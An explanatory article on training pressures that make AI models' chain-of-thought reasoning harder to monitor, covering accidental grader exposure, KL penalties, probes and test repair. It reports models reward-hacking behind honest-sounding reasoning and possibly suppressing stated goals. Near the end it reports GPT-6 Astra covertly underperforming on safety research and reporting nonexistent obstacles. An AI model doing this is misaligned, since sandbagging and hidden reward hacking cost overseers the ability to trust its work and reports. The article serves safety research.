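A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that catches 80 percent of hacks and clears 90 percent of honest runs scores 0.72. The score is useful for common behaviors that the evaluations cover, but it may not reflect the loss of a rare statement about something else.

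Redwood's main worry is a loss of that kind. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of the affected runs, a model wrote that it had a misaligned goal of gaining power, and the grader scored those runs lower but treated all others normally. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and neither of OpenAI's arguments would reveal it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of runs, so this would involve 15 runs in every million. (The review puts the product ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

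Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that this run might have covered ten trillion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1 percent of the affected grader's scores. One percent of 1.5 percent of ten trillion tokens is 1.5 billion, which may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable.

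OpenAI addressed this with experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, for instance to sound more confident. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties OpenAI tested, and all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties. But the experiments did not test rare remarks about a model's goals, which a model may drop much sooner than it changes its general tone.

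Redwood considers substantial harm unlikely. It says OpenAI's investigation removed about 80 percent of the additional concern it would have had about deploying these models. It estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that the training led the models to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similarly worrying things. Even then, Redwood thinks the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, though developers would have lost evidence of the disposition behind the attempt.

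These judgments depend partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, and the most important detail, how much computing power the training used, is a commercial secret.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed models' reasoning during training several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had already exposed a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication had led to exposure in Opus 4. A grader may ignore reasoning it has access to, so exposure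 does not necessarily mean the reasoning was penalized. But when one of these models doesn't mention cheating in its reasoning, a reader can't assume that training had no effect on what the model wrote there.

### Indirect pressure

Redwood warns against focusing too much on avoiding direct penalties on reasoning, because other ways of influencing it may do more harm. One is training on outputs, which can spill over into the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Suppose a grader reads only a model's final report and lowers the score when the report mentions a workaround. The model learns to leave workarounds out of its reports, and it may also leave them out of its reasoning, even though no grader has read that reasoning.

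Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones. If an older model had learned not to mention certain things, the new model could learn to leave them out too, and the developer might struggle to trace the source of the omission. Even harmless examples could affect the new model by teaching it that its reasoning should look presentable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes further ways that training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A limit on time or tokens rewards a model for writing less. A model may also find it easier to reach a rewarded answer if it avoids lines of thought that could lead to an undesirable one. Finally, the reasoning may drift because each training update contains random noise. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little.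 These indirect pressures therefore seem to have been weak in those runs, although OpenAI cautions that much larger runs could turn out differently.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a less obvious source of pressure. Developers usually measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model π and its starting version π₀, this is the average of

log [π(text) / π₀(text)]

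over the texts that the model writes. A text adds more to the distance the less likely the starting model was to write it. The penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

This may be why the models that Golechha and colleagues trained with the penalty often hacked behind honest-sounding reasoning. Suppose the starting model writes an admission and then uses an exploit in 1 of 2,000 attempts, and describes an honest plan but uses the exploit anyway in 1 of 200. A model that always hacks openly is at a distance of log 2,000, or about 7.6, from the starting model, while one that always hacks behind an honest-sounding plan is at log 200, or about 5.3. If each unit of distance lowers the reward by 0.1, the model with the honest-sounding plan gets 0.23 more reward per attempt for the same hack.

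The result depends on how the starting model tends to behave. If it followed an honest plan with an exploit in only 1 of 10,000 attempts, the distance would be about 9.2, and the penalty would favor the open admission. The penalty favors whichever route to the exploit the starting model was most likely to take, so it doesn't always make reasoning less faithful. But a model that has learned to disavow cheating will seldom start by announcing it. Developers could remove the penalty to keep the reasoning open, though Golechha and colleagues often saw more misalignment without it.

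### Looking for the exploit inside the model

Penalizing a model's written reasoning doesn't directly change what the model computes about an exploit. If the model still has to recognize a loophole to use it, its activations may contain evidence that is now missing from its written reasoning. Researchers can look for this evidence with a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the run if the total is high enough. To find the weights, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the model hacked.

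A developer could train a probe before introducing a penalty, then test it afterwards on silent hacks that a program had confirmed. If the probe still flagged them, the penalty would have changed what the model writes more than what it represents. If the probe missed them, the model might have begun to exploit the tests out of habit, without recognizing the exploit, or it might represent the exploit differently. A new probe trained after the penalty could help separate these explanations. If it flagged the hacks that the old one missed, the information would still be there in another form.

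A probe that detects exploits may respond only to the program that the model is about to write. Such a probe would help catch hacks but would not show that the model recognized them as cheating. To test for recognition, researchers would have to compare runs with the same exploit, permitted in some and forbidden in others. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that activations can contain information missing from the text, but it concerned awareness of graders, not exploits that a model had stopped mentioning because of a penalty.

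Feeding the probe's flags back into the reward would recreate the original problem, since a model could then earn more reward by hacking in ways the probe missed. OpenAI regards reading the reasoning and studying a model's internals as complementary, because each has blind spots, and suggests comparing them with its monitorability evaluations.

### Repairing the tests

METR suggests using the monitor differently. When it finds a hack, the developer patches the exploit in the scoring function and does not punish the model. The invented problem from earlier shows why this is better for the reasoning. These are the average rewards relative to the mean, for a model that starts with 18 percent open hacks, 2 percent silent hacks and 80 percent honest attempts:

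| Developer's response | Open hacks | Silent hacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.64 | +0.64 | −0.16 |
| Penalize admissions | −0.10 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| Discard runs with admissions | no update | +0.78 | −0.02 |
| Repair the tests | −0.16 | −0.16 | +0.04 |

Repairing the tests makes open and silent hacks equally less likely, so it doesn't train the model to stop admitting to them. Discarding the runs in which the model admits to hacking, as a way to clean the data, has nearly the same effect as penalizing the reasoning, because the silent hacks remain, still pass the tests and are still strongly reinforced.

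The main drawback of patching exploits is the labor. Someone has to work out how each exploit functions and write a test that blocks it without rejecting honest solutions. METR notes that even on tasks with automatic scoring, telling a clever optimization from a hack can take specialist knowledge. Developers also train on huge numbers of tasks, and a patch removes one exploit without removing the model's tendency to look for others. Some graders have no single fault to repair. If a model earns its reward by convincing a judge, there will nearly always be some way to make the work seem better than it is.

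Keeping the reasoning away from graders is a separate precaution. It deprives them of useful information, because the reasoning may be the only sign that a good-looking program is a hack. It also rules out training that rewards sound reasoning steps, even where the framework predicts that such training would help. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that the separation is hard to maintain. OpenAI's automatic detection system may prevent graders from seeing the reasoning directly, but it can't stop training on outputs from also changing the reasoning.

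Some options avoid training on the reasoning altogether. Inoculation prompting, for example, gives the model permission in advance to use the exploit. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to produce an answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model in this comparison only once and did not count the extra time users would have to wait.

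Follow-up questions take fewer resources because a developer needs to ask them only about suspicious cases. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint meaningfully, and gave a monitor the reasoning the models wrote before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the models had reasoned little the first time. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the replies, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the person asking. That advantage would probably shrink if developers graded the reasoning behind the replies.

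Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human preferences, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Repairing the tests at least doesn't make the evidence worse while developers look for something better. Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which they thought might be fragile.

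### How readable reasoning is now

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. It had tested controllability, a model's ability to change its chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor. A model with little of this ability would struggle to leave an exploit out of its reasoning, even if the omission were rewarded. OpenAI found that current models struggled to control their reasoning, even when told that it was being monitored. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and more post-training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point.

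By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models whose pretraining had made them better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

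The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with the March finding that more post-training was associated with lower controllability. Both could be right, since post-training takes many forms and the models had changed in the meantime. But developers can no longer assume that further training will keep controllability low.

Both abilities make it easier for a model to leave an exploit out of its written reasoning. A model that can carry out the exploit without writing anything down doesn't need to mention it, and a model with good control over its reasoning can omit it deliberately. But neither ability shows that a model hides things. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports from the same study that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

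A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even if no one penalizes it. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI said that direct pressure on the reasoning was not the cause. If more capable models need to write less, avoiding penalties will preserve only part of the evidence in their reasoning.

Anthropic has described a similar change in its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, acknowledged that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without showing it in the text. He added that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. Kaplan still thinks developers can track specific kinds of misbehavior, such as tampering with evaluations, if they improve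 their monitors as the models improve. That may work for actions that leave traces in the record, but it is less clear how a better monitor would recover a motive that the model never wrote down.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by all the available evidence, including actions and outputs, so a model with uninformative reasoning could still be monitorable if its actions were easy to check. In May 2026, Taylor, a researcher at the institute, wrote as a personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, either from their reasoning or because the systems admitted it. Since then, the institute has tracked the properties that make this possible in its tests of unreleased models. Given the weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported on December 2, the May assessment may already be too favorable.

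A recent OpenAI finding shows how little the reasoning can reveal. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In a test with otherwise matched tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

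This poses the same problem of inferring intent when the written reasoning doesn't state it, though it isn't reward hacking. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested a simpler explanation, that Astra finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. The reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, which fits this explanation. Astra may have decided to hold back without writing that down, or it may never have made a decision. Williams also warned that misalignment might become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms.
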